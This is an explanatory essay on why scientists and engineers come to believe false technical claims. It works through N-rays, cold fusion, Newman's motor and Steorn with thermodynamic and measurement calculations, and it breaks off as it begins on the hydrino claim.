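# Why technically trained people believe false and fraudulent technical claims

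## What kinds of false technical claims are there, and what must an energy claim show?

Scientists, engineers, physicians and technical investors have repeatedly accepted technical claims that were unsupported or invented. In 1903 French physicists reported confirming a new kind of radiation that does not exist. In 1989 several laboratories reported cold fusion, a nuclear reaction in a tabletop cell near room temperature, and most physicists soon rejected it. Engineers still test over-unity machines, devices that supposedly deliver more energy than they take in from all sources. Journals have printed fabricated data that expert reviewers had approved. Here, a technically trained audience means the people who judge such claims and have scientific, engineering, mathematical or medical training, whether or not the claim lies in their own specialty. It includes a cardiologist assessing a new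 battery as well as an electrochemist.

### Four kinds of false claim

An honest error is a mistake by someone who is trying to get the answer right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, last revised 2025) gives the example of a paleontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's. When colleagues object, the paleontologist discusses their arguments in depth and will probably accept them if they are strong enough.

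Pathological science is research that keeps reporting an effect that does not exist, usually near the limit of detection. The researcher is sincere, as in honest error, but the mistake is in the measurement method, so it recurs in every new experiment. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at General Electric, coined the term.

Pseudoscience is a body of claims presented as science whose believers do not let tests count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of two biochemists. One runs careless experiments in several areas and has no favorite theory, which most people would call bad science. The other runs equally careless experiments but interprets every one as proof that a certain protein has a role in muscle contraction that other scientists do not accept. The second case is pseudoscience because the biochemist persistently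 defends a doctrine that departs from accepted science. Philosophers have not all agreed on a general test for identifying pseudoscience, though they agree far more about particular cases.

Fraud is a claim that its maker knows is false and uses to gain money, position or credit. In research, the two main forms are fabrication and falsification. The US Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating materials, equipment or data so that the record misrepresents the research. The American term "research misconduct" is broader than fraud as defined here because it also covers plagiarism and reckless conduct, but it explicitly excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Unlike a pseudoscientist, a researcher who cheats to advance a career usually wants the results to agree with established theory, because a surprising result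 invites checks.

### Langmuir's symptoms and the N-rays

Langmuir set out his idea in a talk on 18 December 1953 and never published it. It reached a wide readership when *Physics Today* printed a text that Robert Hall had transcribed and edited, Langmuir and Hall's *Pathological Science* (1989). Langmuir listed six symptoms:

1. The effect stays about the same size however strong its supposed cause, and a barely detectable cause is enough to produce it.
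2. The effect lies close to the limit of detection, or appears only when the experimenter combines a great many observations.
3. Its proponents claim great accuracy.
4. They put forward fantastic theories that run against experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses thought up on the spot.
6. The ratio of supporters to critics climbs to somewhere near 50 percent and then sinks toward nothing.

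One of his examples was the N-ray, a supposed form of radiation announced early in 1903 by René Blondlot, a well-known physicist at the University of Nancy. Hines recounts in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* that at least 30 papers confirmed the rays in less than a year, while laboratories with more sophisticated methods found nothing. Nearly every substance supposedly gave off the rays, except green wood and metal soaked in ether or chloroform. Observers judged by eye, in a dark room, whether a spark or a line of phosphorescent paint had brightened slightly.

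The American physicist Robert Wood visited a laboratory that was getting positive results and described what he saw in a letter to *Nature* in September 1904, which Hines reprints. Wood could see no brightening, and his hosts told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He asked them to watch the screen and call out when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They called bright and dark alternately while his hand was still, and when he moved it, their calls bore no relation to the movements.

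Wood then tested the prism, which was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenters located peaks in that spectrum to within a tenth of a millimeter, although the beam entered through a slit two or three millimeters wide. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and they still reported the peaks in the same places. *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, says Blondlot insisted that he saw the same pattern; Wood's own letter names neither the man nor the laboratory. Wood also asked his hosts to tell from the screen which way round he had set the prism. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would be wrong all three times about one time in eight, so the result is consistent with guessing but not with an effect that anyone could plainly see. Finally, Wood replaced a steel file, a supposed source of the rays, with a piece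 of wood of the same size and shape. The observer, who did not know about the switch, continued to see the improvement.

Several of the symptoms appear here: a faint effect, claims of precision, excuses about eyes and fatigue, and a quick rise in supporters followed by a decline. After Wood's letter, the French Academy received only one more paper confirming the rays.

Some scientists treated the list as sufficient grounds for rejecting a claim. Christopher Cooper objected to this in a letter published in Physics Today's *Second Opinions on 'Pathological Science'* (1990). He argued that a faint effect leaves room for bias but does not prove it, and that a rule against faint effects would throw out a large part of modern experimental science. Scientists defending conventional theories also improvise explanations when challenged. Cooper thought that only the first symptom had real diagnostic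 value by itself, and that even it justified only suspicion. A determined critic, he wrote, could have applied the label to every controversial experiment he could think of, however it turned out.

Langmuir himself gave some support to that worry. Another of the letters quotes a 1938 newspaper report in which he said he could not yet find anything wrong with J. B. Rhine's experiments on extrasensory perception, but felt they had every indication of being wrong. K. Ramakrishna Rao, who wrote the letter, directed the institute that Rhine had founded, so he was not neutral. The remark still shows how people can use a list of symptoms in place of an examination.

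Wood ended his letter by proposing a test with two sealed aluminum screens, one containing wet paper and the other dry, of which only one would let N-rays through. One person would change the screens and keep the record. Another would expose a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place. If the rays were real, the photographs would match the record.

### How a claim moves from one kind to another

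Fraud depends on what the person making the claim knows, pathological science on how people measure, and pseudoscience on how they respond when a test goes against them. The same claim can therefore fall into different categories depending on who makes it and when. An inventor may lie to an engineer, who then repeats the claim in good faith. A physicist may begin with an honest misreading, build a faulty method around it, and end up explaining away every failed replication. Blondlot continued to look for N-rays after he retired in 1909.

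The move from sincerity to fraud is harder to document. Robert Park, a physicist and well-known critic of such claims, told a meeting that many claimants start out sincere and then find themselves in a position from which they do not know how to retreat (APS News, *Trio Takes Aim Against Spread of Pseudo-Science*, 1995). He described "a very thin line between foolishness and fraud" and said that followers often carry on after the originator has lost confidence. Park had met many claimants and his account is plausible, but it is an impression and does not establish what any particular person knew.

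To judge whether an error was honest, the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends that institutions go back to the raw records, look for a pattern across the researcher's other papers and grant applications, and ask whether an innocent mistake is scientifically plausible. Where there are many allegations, a committee can check whether most of the errors pushed the data toward the hypothesis. This check is good at separating random errors from systematic ones, but less good at separating fraud from self-deception, because both can push data toward the hypothesis. For example, Wood suspected that whoever took the N-ray photographs, knowing which exposure was which, had unconsciously made one of them a fraction of a second longer.

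A reasonable claim can also become unreasonable as knowledge grows. Medieval designers of perpetual motion machines had no theory that ruled out their wheels, and Prebys, a physicist then at Fermilab, argues in a lecture on free-energy claims that they were acting as good scientists. A designer who offers the same wheel today has to ignore several centuries of tests.

### What an energy claim must show

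Energy claims have an advantage for the skeptic, which is that energy can be added up. The first law of thermodynamics, or conservation of energy, gives the rule:

ΔU = Q − W

Here ΔU is the change in the energy stored inside a system, Q is the heat that goes in, and W is the work that comes out, including electrical work. A machine that ends each cycle in the state it started in has a ΔU of zero over that cycle, so it must take in as much energy as it gives out.

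The second law limits what anyone can do with the energy. It concerns a quantity called entropy, which rises by Q/T when heat Q flows into a body at absolute temperature T and falls by the same amount when the heat flows out. The total entropy of a closed system never decreases, so heat passes from hot to cold unaided, but moving it the other way takes work. According to Prebys, no confirmed experiment has violated either law.

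A heat pump might draw 1 kW of electricity and deliver 3 kW of heat to a house. Its coefficient of performance (COP), the useful heat delivered divided by the energy the user supplies, is 3. The other 2 kW comes from the outdoor air, which the pump cools. The COP doesn't count that heat as an input, so it can look as if the pump creates energy, even though the total input and the output are both 3 kW.

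The second law holds too. Suppose that it is 0°C outside (273 kelvin) and 20°C inside (293 kelvin). Each second the outdoor air loses 2,000 joules, and its entropy falls by 2,000/273, or about 7.3 joules per kelvin. The house gains 3,000 joules, and its entropy rises by 3,000/293, or about 10.2. The total goes up by 2.9, so the process is allowed. The same bookkeeping gives the highest COP possible between two temperatures:

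maximum COP = T(inside) / (T(inside) − T(outside)) = 293/20 ≈ 14.7

A COP of 3 is therefore modest. The owner also can't unplug the pump and run it on its own heat, because even an ideal engine working between 293 and 273 kelvin turns only 20/293 of the heat it receives into work, a little under 7 percent. From 3 kW of heat it would recover about 205 watts, but the pump needs 1,000 watts. Even a perfect pump and a perfect engine together would produce only enough work to keep the pump running.

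Suppose a motor in a closed machine turns a generator, which powers both the motor and a 60-watt lamp. If the motor draws 1,000 watts and both motor and generator are 90 percent efficient, the motor delivers 900 watts to the generator, which produces 810. The motor and lamp together need 1,060 watts, so the machine is 250 watts short. Even with perfect parts, it would be short by the 60 watts the lamp uses. Adding gears or transformers would not help, because gears trade torque for speed and transformers trade voltage for current, and neither puts out more power than it takes in.

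Such a machine can still run for a while on stored energy. A concealed battery holding 1 kilowatt-hour would cover a shortfall of 250 watts for four hours, long enough for an afternoon's demonstration. If the inventor says that the machine draws heat from the room and turns all of it into electricity, the claim satisfies the first law of thermodynamics but violates the second, which forbids a decrease in total entropy. Converting 60 watts of heat from air at 293 kelvin this way would lower the air's entropy by about 0.2 joules per kelvin each second without raising entropy anywhere else.

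A convincing test must therefore account for everything that enters or leaves the device, including heat from the surroundings. It must also either show that the device ends in the state it started in, or run longer than any energy store of that size and weight could last.

Some claims break neither law. An experimenter may report excess heat, meaning heat beyond what the known inputs and chemical reactions explain, and attribute it to a new nuclear source, as cold fusion researchers do. The laws of thermodynamics can't show whether such a claim is true, so it has to be judged by the measurements. Suppose 100 watts of electricity go into a cell and the instruments show 110 watts of heat coming out. Over a day, the extra 10 watts add up to 864 kilojoules, about what burning six grams of hydrogen releases. The experimenter has to rule out both a chemical source of that size and a calibration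 error of 10 percent.

Someone can know that a machine must have a hidden energy source and still be unable to find it. According to APS News, Hal Lewis, who spoke alongside Park at the 1995 meeting, admitted that even a scientist with a doctorate cannot always locate one. He thought this hardly mattered when a device would violate the second law, but the difficulty matters a good deal to an engineer whom an investor has asked to inspect the device and report on it.

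### Two meanings of "susceptible"

To say that technically trained people are susceptible to false claims can mean that they fall for such claims more readily than lay people do, or only that they still fall for some despite their training. An entry in The Encyclopedia of Clinical Psychology (2015) takes the second, weaker view, that pseudoscientific claims "can fool even well-trained individuals".

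A single well-documented case, such as the N-rays, is enough to establish the weaker statement. The N-rays don't support the stronger one, that training makes people more susceptible. Nobody asked lay people to look for N-rays, so everyone who wrongly reported them in a journal was bound to be a scientist, and the many physicists who looked and saw nothing had the same training as those who saw something. Case histories in general have the same limitation, because they record failures among people whose job was to judge and seldom count the trained people who declined to believe. To show that training increases susceptibility, a researcher would have to present the same claims, including true ones, to trained and untrained people and compare how often each group is wrong.

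## Why did so many scientists believe in cold fusion in 1989, and where does the claim stand now?

At a press conference at the University of Utah on 23 March 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton said they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, powers the stars, and physicists had spent decades trying to harness it in extremely hot gas. Pons and Fleischmann said they had done it near room temperature by passing a current through heavy water, water made with a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. The press release included the phrase "an inexhaustible source of energy", according to *Genie in a Bottle*, a Scientific American blog post that argues against cold fusion.

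Other scientists had no paper to read that day. The two chemists feared that Steven Jones, a competitor at nearby Brigham Young University, would announce first. They were also applying for patents, which they gave as their reason for withholding details. Their first paper, in April, was short and dealt mainly with heat. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) lists what the April paper omitted or left unclear, including how to prepare the palladium, load it with deuterium and calibrate the instruments, and what control experiments the chemists had run. This history is sympathetic to cold fusion, and Messinger and Metzler do research in the field.

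Many scientists nevertheless took the announcement seriously, partly because of who was making it. Fleischmann was one of the leading electrochemists of his day and had first published on palladium and deuterium in 1948. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher who had early access to him, reports that Fleischmann began the experiments after noticing larger errors in heat measurements on palladium with deuterium than with ordinary hydrogen. Fleischmann took the discrepancy as a clue, but it could equally have meant that deuterium cells are hard to measure.

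### How the cell seemed to produce heat

The cell had a palladium cathode (the negative electrode) and a platinum anode. An electric current split heavy water into deuterium and oxygen. Some of the deuterium entered the palladium, which absorbs it readily, and the rest bubbled away.

To look for excess heat, the experimenter compares the heat coming out of the cell with the heat that the electricity should produce. The electrical power going in is the current times the voltage. Some of that power goes into splitting the water, and it leaves with the gases. For heavy water this share corresponds to about 1.54 volts, so in a cell that lets its gases escape:

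expected heat = current × (voltage − 1.54)

Suppose the cell draws 0.2 amperes at 5 volts. The electricity supplies 1 watt and the gases carry off about 0.31 watts, so the remaining 0.69 watts should appear as heat. If the instruments show 0.79 watts of heat, the experimenter reports an excess of 0.1 watts.

The calculation assumes that the gases leave the cell. If a third of the deuterium and oxygen recombined inside it, they would release about 0.1 watts of heat, which would account for the whole excess.

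Nathan Lewis, a chemist at Caltech, raised three further objections, which Messinger and colleagues take from a 1994 essay by his colleague David Goodstein. One was that the cell could have local hot spots. In a simple calorimeter, the experimenter infers the heat from how much warmer the cell is than the bath around it. If each watt warms the cell by 15 degrees, then 0.69 watts should warm it by 10.4 degrees and 0.79 watts by 11.9. A thermometer in a patch of liquid 1.5 degrees warmer than average would produce the entire 0.1-watt difference.

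Lewis also suspected that the cell was storing chemical energy and releasing it later. A cubic centimetre of palladium weighs 12 grams, and if it holds seven deuterium atoms for every ten of palladium, burning that deuterium would release nearly 12 kilojoules, enough to supply 0.1 watts for about 32 hours. Excess heat lasting an afternoon therefore proves little unless the experimenter has added up the energy since charging began, but a steady excess lasting months would far exceed what the deuterium could store.

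His remaining complaint was that there were too few control experiments. An obvious control is an identical cell filled with ordinary water, which should also show excess heat if the calorimeter is at fault. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, made the same complaint in an editorial that April.

### The missing neutrons

Physicists looked for radiation. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they almost always do so in one of two ways, each about equally likely:

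deuterium + deuterium → helium-3 + neutron (3.27 MeV released)

deuterium + deuterium → tritium + proton (4.03 MeV released)

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The average release is 3.65 MeV, or 5.84 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat requires

1 / (5.84 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second

Half of these reactions produce a neutron, so a cell generating one watt would emit about 860 billion neutrons a second. Anyone standing a metre away without shielding would exceed a radiation worker's annual dose limit within a minute. Even the 0.1 watts in the example would produce about 86 billion neutrons a second.

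Neutron counting is also far more sensitive than calorimetry. In *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target*, Chen, Maiwald and colleagues (2025) counted about one neutron for every 64 fusion reactions, against a background of about one count every five seconds. In their apparatus, one extra count per second corresponds to about 0.04 billionths of a watt of fusion power. A calorimeter that resolves a hundredth of a watt is more than a hundred million times less sensitive.

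The missing neutrons showed that ordinary deuterium fusion could not be producing the heat, though they did not prove that there was no heat. Anyone who accepted the heat as nuclear therefore also had to accept a new nuclear process. Fleischmann and Pons had offered a gamma-ray spectrum as evidence of radiation, but they got it wrong, which Messinger and colleagues concede was a blunder.

### Why chemists and physicists weighed the same report differently

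Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other. At low energy they can fuse only by tunnelling, a quantum effect in which a particle passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. For two bare deuterium nuclei the probability is roughly proportional to

exp(−31.4 / √E)

where E is the collision energy in thousands of electronvolts (keV). Lowering E from 6.5 to 0.25 keV cuts the probability by a factor of about 10²². Thermal motion at room temperature supplies only about 0.000025 keV. A physicist who knew this would start out thinking the claim almost certainly false, and would then find that the neutrons were absent as well.

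Electrochemists knew that a modest voltage can force a large amount of deuterium into palladium. Researchers at the University of British Columbia say that one volt in their cell loaded as much deuterium as normally takes 800 atmospheres of pressure. Someone who works with such cells might well suspect that odd things happen inside the metal. Speculation that palladium could help hydrogen nuclei react went back to the chemist Friedrich Paneth in the 1920s. But high pressure doesn't imply that the nuclei are close together. In fully loaded palladium, neighbouring deuterium nuclei are about 0.29 nanometres apart, nearly four times as far as the two nuclei in an ordinary deuterium molecule.

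The chemists also reasoned that because the cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could supply, the source had to be nuclear. They were well qualified to rule out chemical reactions, but much less qualified to say what a nuclear reaction should look like. Physicists could rule out ordinary fusion but had less experience with palladium electrodes. If both groups were right within their own fields, either the heat measurements were wrong or the heat came from a process unknown to science. Fleischmann's supporters trusted his measurements, so they leaned toward an unknown process.

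Opinion did not split neatly between chemists and physicists. Lewis, a critic, was a chemist. Julian Schwinger, a physicist who had won a Nobel Prize for quantum electrodynamics, spent part of his last years looking for a mechanism by which the palladium lattice might make fusion possible. He took the Utah interpretation as a working hypothesis and said people should be neither true believers nor disbelievers. When *Physical Review Letters* rejected his paper, he resigned from the American Physical Society in protest at the reviewers' contempt.

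### From the first confirmations to the November report

Laboratories around the world rushed to build cells. In April a team at Texas A&M reported excess heat and a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported neutrons. Both withdrew their results almost immediately, according to Scientific American. John Bockris, an eminent electrochemist at Texas A&M, also reported positive results. For a few weeks, scientists following the news could see several apparent confirmations from respectable institutions, while failed replications took longer to accumulate.

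On 1 May the American Physical Society held a session on cold fusion in Baltimore. Goodstein thought only two of the talks mattered, one by Lewis and one by Steven Koonin, a theoretical physicist at Caltech. He believed that together they put cold fusion outside mainstream science, just over five weeks after the press conference. Koonin called Pons and Fleischmann "delusional".

Messinger and colleagues object that most of the failed attempts were not replications, because the experimenters had to invent much of the procedure. They have a point about 1989. Hagelstein says Fleischmann and Pons reported excess heat in only 10 to 20 percent of their cathodes, while a well-known failed attempt at MIT used only one. If the true rate were 15 percent, a laboratory testing one cathode would find no excess heat 85 percent of the time, and a laboratory testing ten would find none about 20 percent of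 the time.

But occasional instrument faults would also produce scattered positive results, and an effect that appears unpredictably is hard to distinguish from such faults. Because the success rate was low, supporters could dismiss almost any failure.

Scientists remained divided into the autumn. In October the National Science Foundation and the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the US power companies, held a meeting of advocates and sceptics in Washington. Paul Chu and John Appleby, who chaired the meeting, said that equipment or human error could not explain the effects. Edward Teller, the nuclear physicist, thought the phenomenon was unlikely to be real but wanted the research to continue as pure science.

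A US Department of Energy panel visited laboratories, held five public meetings and reported on 8 November. It found no convincing evidence that the reported heat would lead to a useful source of energy, and said fusion of this kind would require "an entirely new nuclear process". The panel advised against special funding or research centres but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments through existing channels. It also wanted experiments to use cells that recombined all their gases, to remove uncertainty about how much energy escapes.

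The report's preamble was more cautious than its conclusions. Norman Ramsey, the panel's co-chairman and a new Nobel laureate, had threatened to resign unless the panel included it. The preamble said that supporters could dismiss any negative experiment as one that had failed for unknown reasons, so the panel could not say categorically that every claim was false. It added that even one short but valid episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary.

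The public verdict was much harsher. In March 1990 Maddox wrote a farewell to cold fusion in *Nature*, and his colleague David Lindley asked in the same issue whether "unrestrained mockery" might have ended it sooner. The remaining researchers increasingly held their own conferences and published for one another.

### The second government review and the Google study

At researchers' request, the Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again in 2004, by which time many in the field called it low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR). Eighteen panellists reviewed a survey paper by Hagelstein, the chemist Michael McKubre and others, and nine of them also attended a one-day meeting. Twelve found the evidence inconclusive, five found it somewhat convincing and one was completely convinced. Scientific American says they were judging the evidence for excess heat, but according to the report as quoted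 by Messinger and colleagues, they were judging the evidence for nuclear reactions, which is a stronger claim than excess heat. Nearly all the panellists agreed that agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals, but no dedicated federal programme followed.

Google paid for a much more thorough test. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at UBC, joined in 2015, and the group grew to about 30 scientists at several institutions. Berlinguette says in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that they aimed to produce credible new data, not to validate old claims. They kept quiet until 2019, when they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. They had also found it very difficult to create the conditions that proponents say are necessary, especially high concentrations of deuterium in the metal, so they did not regard the question as closed.

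This null result is stronger evidence than the failures of 1989, because the team had years to work, modern instruments and a sponsor hoping for a breakthrough. Messinger and colleagues reply that the Google groups still lacked a full recipe, which may be true, although researchers in the field had by then had thirty years to write one.

Google's involvement made the subject safer for others to fund. The European Union awarded about €4 million to one consortium and €5.7 million to another in 2020. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for early-stage energy technology, held a workshop in 2021 and then gave about $10 million to eight projects. In its notice for the workshop, the agency acknowledged that, after more than 30 years, there was no widely accepted experiment that anyone could repeat on demand. It therefore gave priority to detecting neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles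 over measuring heat. Such radiation is direct evidence of a nuclear reaction, whereas people can always dispute whether excess heat was measured correctly.

### What the recent beam experiments show

Two recent experiments have produced fusion in palladium, but they don't vindicate Pons and Fleischmann. Both used an accelerator, whereas Pons and Fleischmann claimed fusion without bombarding the palladium with ions. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) points out that Mark Oliphant and Ernest Rutherford had already produced fusion in 1934 by firing deuterium ions at a target containing deuterium.

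Chen and colleagues, working in Berlinguette's laboratory, fired deuterium ions at 30 keV into one side of a palladium target. When the neutron rate had levelled off, they switched on an electrochemical cell that pushed more deuterium in from the other side. The rate rose by an average of 15 percent, with gains of 15, 11 and 18 percent in three targets. When they used ordinary water in the cell, the rate fell by 88 percent, as expected if ordinary hydrogen was displacing the deuterium.

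The paper showed that electrochemistry can raise the rate of beam-driven fusion by loading more deuterium into the target, but not that it can start fusion. In a separate test on a target already full of deuterium from the beam, the team switched the accelerating voltage off and on. The neutron count fell to background, about 0.2 a second, when the voltage was off and returned to about 184 a second when it came back on.

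The experiment did not produce useful energy either. The fusion reactions released about 6 billionths of a watt for 15 watts put into the beam. The electrochemical cell used another 0.76 watts and added less than one billionth of a watt of fusion power. The paper's supplement nevertheless describes the improvement as "a net energy gain", although the calculation was of a tiny rise in the ratio of output to input. Berlinguette says that the reactor is not an energy-generating device.

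The second experiment, reported in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2026), had a more surprising result. It bombarded palladium and titanium with much slower ions, at collision energies from 6.5 keV down to 0.25 keV. The fusion yield fell as the ions slowed, as the tunnelling formula predicts, but it stopped falling below about 2 keV. At 0.25 keV, it was more than 10¹⁸ times the yield expected from bare nuclei.

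That factor is enormous because the expected yield is close to zero. Physicists already knew that electrons in a metal partly shield the charges of the nuclei, which makes fusion easier, but the standard models of shielding do not predict a floor in the yield. The authors suggest that defects near the surface trap deuterium and strengthen the effect, but they do not rule out other explanations.

A steady background, or a few ions moving faster than the rest, could also make a falling yield appear to level off. The team measured the background for more than 350 hours and judged the spread in ion energy, about 5 percent, too small to explain the result. Neutron counts confirmed the fusion only at the higher energies, so the evidence for the floor comes from protons. An independent group still needs to repeat the measurement. This paper and the UBC one are not fully independent, because Thomas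 Schenkel of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is an author of both.

Karahadian and colleagues also loaded the metal electrochemically with the beam off, which is the test that matters most for the 1989 claim, and found no protons or neutrons above background. They state that fusion rates in solids are not currently relevant for energy production. Messinger and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as a sign that the ARPA-E programme is succeeding. The programme may be succeeding at careful nuclear measurement, but this experiment does not provide the missing demonstration of fusion in a cell without a beam.

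### What proponents and critics make of the record

Messinger and colleagues think it highly probable that scientists in 1989 rejected some interesting new science. They also see a significant chance, which they decline to quantify, that an important energy technology was lost as a result. They are nearly certain that the dismissal was reckless. They argue that if cold fusion might have replaced fossil fuels, wrongly rejecting it would have been far worse than spending some money on a mistake. They add that ridicule then made it risky for anyone to look again, which Huw Price, a philosopher and co-author, calls a reputation trap. They disclose that Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team in the ARPA-E programme and received support from the Anthropocene Institute. They call their own history partial, meaning both incomplete and biased.

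The consequences of being wrong are a good reason to run tests, but they don't affect whether the effect exists. As evidence that it does, proponents point to later experiments. In December 1993, Goodstein heard the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi report that new work had answered all three of Lewis's objections, and that excess heat appeared almost every time the palladium held more than 85 deuterium atoms per 100 palladium atoms. If that threshold had proved reliable, it would have given the field the repeatable procedure it lacked, but ARPA-E was still looking for one in 2021.

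McKubre knew of only one exact engineering replication of the original work, which the engineer Lonchampt and his team reported in 1996. They found up to 5 percent excess heat below 70°C, about 10 percent between 70 and 99°C, and as much as 150 percent at boiling. They estimated their maximum error at 1 percent of the input power. Heat is hardest to measure at boiling, where they found the largest excess, because a boiling cell can throw out droplets as well as steam, and counting the droplets as steam overestimates the heat.

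Some trained outsiders have changed their minds after looking closely. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* sent Robert Duncan, a physicist at the University of Missouri and an expert in measuring energy, to an Israeli laboratory that was reporting excess heat. He went as a sceptic, spent two days checking the measurements and came back convinced that the heat was real. He later founded a research institute on the subject. But Richard Garwin, a physicist who had served on the 1989 panel, was not persuaded when he visited McKubre's laboratory in 1993. He praised the work as serious and competent and found no huge blunder, but he identified possible problems and measurement errors and concluded that the data did not support any finding of excess heat.

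Proponents still struggle to reproduce their results. McKubre counted 50 unmistakable instances of excess heat in 50,000 hours of experiments. Garwin thought it absurd to treat the experiments that support cold fusion as valid and those that don't as flawed. Messinger and colleagues reply that the materials are poorly understood and that trial and error has often preceded theory. But outsiders have no procedure that reliably produces excess heat, and Pons and Fleischmann's claim of usable heat from fusion in an electrolytic cell remains unsupported.

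Companies have continued to pursue cold fusion. In August 2026 Berkeley Lab (2026) offered industry a licence for a method that uses alpha particles from a radioactive source to trigger fusion in metals and so generate radiation and heat, though a licensing notice is not an experimental result. Earlier commercial efforts include the E-Cat, a sealed heater that the Italian inventor Andrea Rossi promoted from 2011. The best-funded company that Messinger and colleagues describe is Clean Planet, which the Japanese businessman Hideki Yoshino founded in 2012. It works with Tohoku University, has investment from Mitsubishi Corporation and the boiler manufacturer Miura, and in 2025 won a grant of 1 billion yen, about $6.8 million, from the Tokyo city government. In 2021 it agreed to develop industrial boilers with Miura, and a Japanese trade publication reported that they would reach the market in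 2023. In January 2026 Messinger and colleagues still described a working prototype as something the company might one day release.

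## Why do engineers keep testing machines said to break the laws of physics?

Unlike cold fusion, some machines that inventors have offered would break a law of thermodynamics, or an equally basic rule, if they worked. Engineers and physicists have kept agreeing to test them. Agreeing to test a machine does not mean believing in it, and several of the testers described below found nothing. Others measured something small that they could not explain, and the inventors treated that as a first step.

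### Joseph Newman's motor

Joseph Newman, a self-educated inventor from Mississippi, built a motor from a large copper coil and a rotating magnet. He ran it on batteries and said it put out more energy than it took in. According to Science's *Newman's Impossible Motor* (1984), the US Patent Office refused him a patent because the invention "smacks of a perpetual motion machine". Newman replied that the motor converted mass into energy, so its energy supply was finite.

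His reply made the claim hard to check by weighing. By E = mc², producing a kilowatt for a year uses up about a third of a milligram of mass, far too little to notice in a coil weighing tens of kilograms. The only practical test was to compare the power going in with the power coming out.

Newman's machine impressed some technically trained people. William Schuyler, a former patent commissioner whom the court appointed to examine the case, called the evidence for Newman overwhelming. Roger Hastings, who had a doctorate, also supported Newman and wrote *A Description of the Newman Motor* (1985).

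A motor like this is easy to mismeasure, because its current comes in short pulses and its coil stores energy. The power that counts is

average power = average of (voltage × current)

with both taken at the same instant. Ordinary meters average the voltage and the current separately, and the product of the two readings can be badly wrong. Suppose that AC meters on a coil show 100 volts and 1 ampere, but the current lags the voltage by 80 degrees of a cycle. The readings multiply to 100 watts. The true power is 100 × cos 80°, or about 17 watts, because most of the energy flows into the coil's magnetic field and straight back out. If the batteries supply 30 watts, the efficiency is 58 percent, but an engineer who multiplies the readings gets 333 percent.

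Pulses can also make the input look too small. Many cheap AC meters take the average size of the current and multiply it by 1.11, which is correct only for a smooth sine wave. Suppose a current flows only 1 percent of the time, in 10-ampere pulses that alternate in direction. It heats a resistor as much as a steady current of 1 ampere, but the meter shows 0.11 amperes. Heating depends on the square of the current, so the engineer would underestimate it by a factor of about eighty. Engineers can avoid this error with an instrument that samples voltage and current together many times within each pulse and multiplies each pair.

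In 1986, under a court order, the National Bureau of Standards tested Joseph Newman's motor for more than two months. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986) found in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* that the input exceeded the output under every condition they tried. The magazine Invention & Technology described the device as converting direct current from 116 nine-volt batteries into alternating current. Its efficiency ranged from 27 to 67 percent, lower than that of several machines already on sale.

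Newman called the results biased and meaningless, according to Leary, who covered the tests for the Associated Press. Newman's supporters objected that the engineers had suppressed the coil's voltage spikes by connecting resistors across it, and had drained away high-frequency current by grounding it. A load does change how such a machine runs, but anyone who wants to use surplus energy has to connect one, and a resistor is a good load for measurement because it turns all the power it takes into heat.

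The court upheld the refusal of the patent. By then Newman had put about $700,000 into developing and defending the machine, according to *Will Joseph Newman's Energy Machine Revolutionize the World?* (Cawthon, 1986). He was still demonstrating it in 2005, when he announced in *The Energy Machine of Joseph Newman* (Newman, 2005) that a version running on 30 volts of batteries had cleared the way for mass production. Prebys thinks Newman was probably not a con man and honestly believed in his motor.

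### Steorn's invitation to sceptics

Unlike Newman, who fought the experts, the Dublin company Steorn sought them out. In August 2006 it advertised in *The Economist* that it had a source of free, clean and constant energy, and challenged sceptical scientists to form a jury and test it. The device, later called Orbo, used permanent magnets. The offer was attractive to technical readers because anyone who was sure the claim was false had a chance to prove it.

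A magnet speeds up a piece of iron as the iron approaches and slows it by the same amount as it leaves, so a rotor gains no energy over a full turn. Steorn said it had found a way around this by exploiting the time magnetic materials take to respond to a changing field. The delay is real, but it normally wastes energy as heat.

The supposed gain is also hard to measure, because it is a small difference between two large quantities. If a rotor picks up 1 joule on the way in and gives back 1 joule on the way out, an error of 1 percent in either figure can look like a gain of 0.01 joules per turn. At ten turns a second, the apparent gain is a tenth of a watt.

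Steorn's public demonstration in London in July 2007 failed, and the company blamed heat from the lighting. In June 2009 the jury reported unanimously that Steorn's attempts had not shown any production of energy, and the jury stopped work. Steorn disputed the verdict, saying it had given the jury only data on magnetic effects because of early difficulties, which it had since solved. That December it publicly displayed a version of its machine in Dublin, connected to a battery.

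### Brilliant Light Power and the hydrino

In 1991 Randell Mills, who trained as a physician, founded the company now called Brilliant Light Power and offered a different explanation for the heat that cold fusion researchers were reporting. He said it came from ordinary hydrogen atoms shrinking into a smaller form, the hydrino.

In standard physics the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies:

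E = −13.6 / n² electronvolts, where n = 1, 2, 3 and so on

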